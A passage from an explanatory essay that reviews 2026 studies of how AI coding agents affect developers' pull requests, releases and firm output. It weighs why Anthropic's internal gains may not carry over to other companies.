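Better evidence comes from a company that buys its coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines an unnamed, mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

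The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-created, and the share had risen fastest after Opus 4.5 came out. Anthropic measures its AI-written share by lines of code, not pull requests, and that share was above 80% in May, so this company had come close to Anthropic's way of working.

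The researchers estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it. They then adjusted for how much output changed over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. If one developer went from 20 to 30 pull requests a month after adopting AI, while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, the estimated gain from AI would be 36% (1.5 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.36), not 50%.

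By April 2026, the estimated gain was about 1.5 times. This estimate leaves out any help that reached everyone at once, such as AI reviewers, so He and colleagues put AI's effect on the company's output between 1.5 and 2.1 times. The size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods gave average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%. Neither result was statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

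Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise either. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but not against hidden faults, because developers undo a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that removing the change is the best solution. People also reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company had the same bottleneck as Anthropic and dealt with it in much the same way.

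### From code to finished software

Pull requests are a step short of software that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks output through to releases, the numbered versions that developers publish. It covers more than 100,000 developers with public projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because a developer who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 might have used it privately. The table shows the estimated combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

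| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't publish software. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

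The researchers explain the difference by how poorly extra code makes up for a shortage of human work at the next stage, such as reviewing. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. In a simplified version of their model, code and human work start out equally important and the amount of human work stays fixed. If the amount of code rises by a factor of *c*, output rises by a factor of

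(½*c*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3).

Twice as much code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. Engineers can exceed these gains if they use the time they save to review and release code.

The number of new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores has grown since mid-2025. But people's total use of new apps in the three months after launch hasn't risen in any of these stores, and a larger share of the apps fail to attract even a modest audience.

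Releases are a rough measure of output, since one may fix a spelling mistake and another may contain a year's work. The developers in the study adopted their tools no later than 2025, before the models behind most of Anthropic's gains came out. Public projects may also not be typical of work inside companies.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analyzed 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes, assigned tasks and calendar events. Coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive, but only part of the gain carried through to the firms' software output or employment. With agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

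### Why Anthropic may be unusual

Anthropic's staff can use new models before customers can, as they did with Mythos Preview. It isn't clear how much this helps. He and colleagues found no measurable difference in gains between developers who used AI and those who didn't after any of three new Claude models came out. But by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

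AI companies also spend much more on agents than other companies do. In August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, or about $12,600 over 21 working days. The company that doubled its pull requests spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April. It had set no limit on spending, so price alone can't explain the difference. Part of it may be that other companies have less work ready to hand to dozens of agents. The company's spending was also catching up, after rising twentyfold in nine months.

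Anthropic's engineers can change Claude Code and the systems they use to review and store code when these cause problems. Most companies can write better instructions for an agent but have to wait for its supplier to fix the agent itself.

The age of the code may matter most. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its code is relatively new. A study of a company whose oldest code dates from 2012 found that using AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the gain was only 12%, which could have been chance. METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down, involved mature projects too. But newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason. Even so, a bank with forty-year-old software probably can't expect Anthropic's results soon.

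### Is Anthropic just ahead of everyone else?

Engineers and researchers outside Anthropic mostly object to the idea that more AI-written code means much more finished work. Alfonso Graziano, AI technical lead at the software developer Nearform, told LeadDev that more code "doesn't automatically translate into more value being shipped". In a blog post reviewing the study by Demirer and colleagues, and also called *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), the computer scientist Murat Demirbas observes that engineering managers haven't seen their shipping times shrink by a factor of five. Neither was answering Amodei's remark at Davos, but the objection applies to it, because a company whose engineers write no code may still finish its products only a little sooner.

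Meta's experience fits this view. SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026), which retells a Reuters investigation, reports that code changes on Meta's internal platforms rose by 220%. Meta had planned for agents to take over much of its employees' daily work and considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%. But in May 2026 Mark Zuckerberg cancelled a second, larger round of layoffs the evening before the first began. Productivity may not have been the only reason, since staff morale had also fallen sharply.

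In January 2026, Cherny predicted that "most of the industry will see similar stats in the coming months" for the share of code that AI writes, though he said some companies would take longer. He has been partly right. Google reached 75% by April, and an ordinary software company reached about 90% of its pull requests, but the averages in the surveys were still below half.

His prediction doesn't answer the objection about finished work. The best reply to that objection is that companies need time to adapt. He and colleagues found a gain of only about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the eventual 1.5-fold gain came with continued use. Demirer and colleagues also expect the bottlenecks to ease if models write code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages. Anthropic has already handed much of its code review to Claude, so its results should be an early test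 of whether doing so produces more useful software or only more code.
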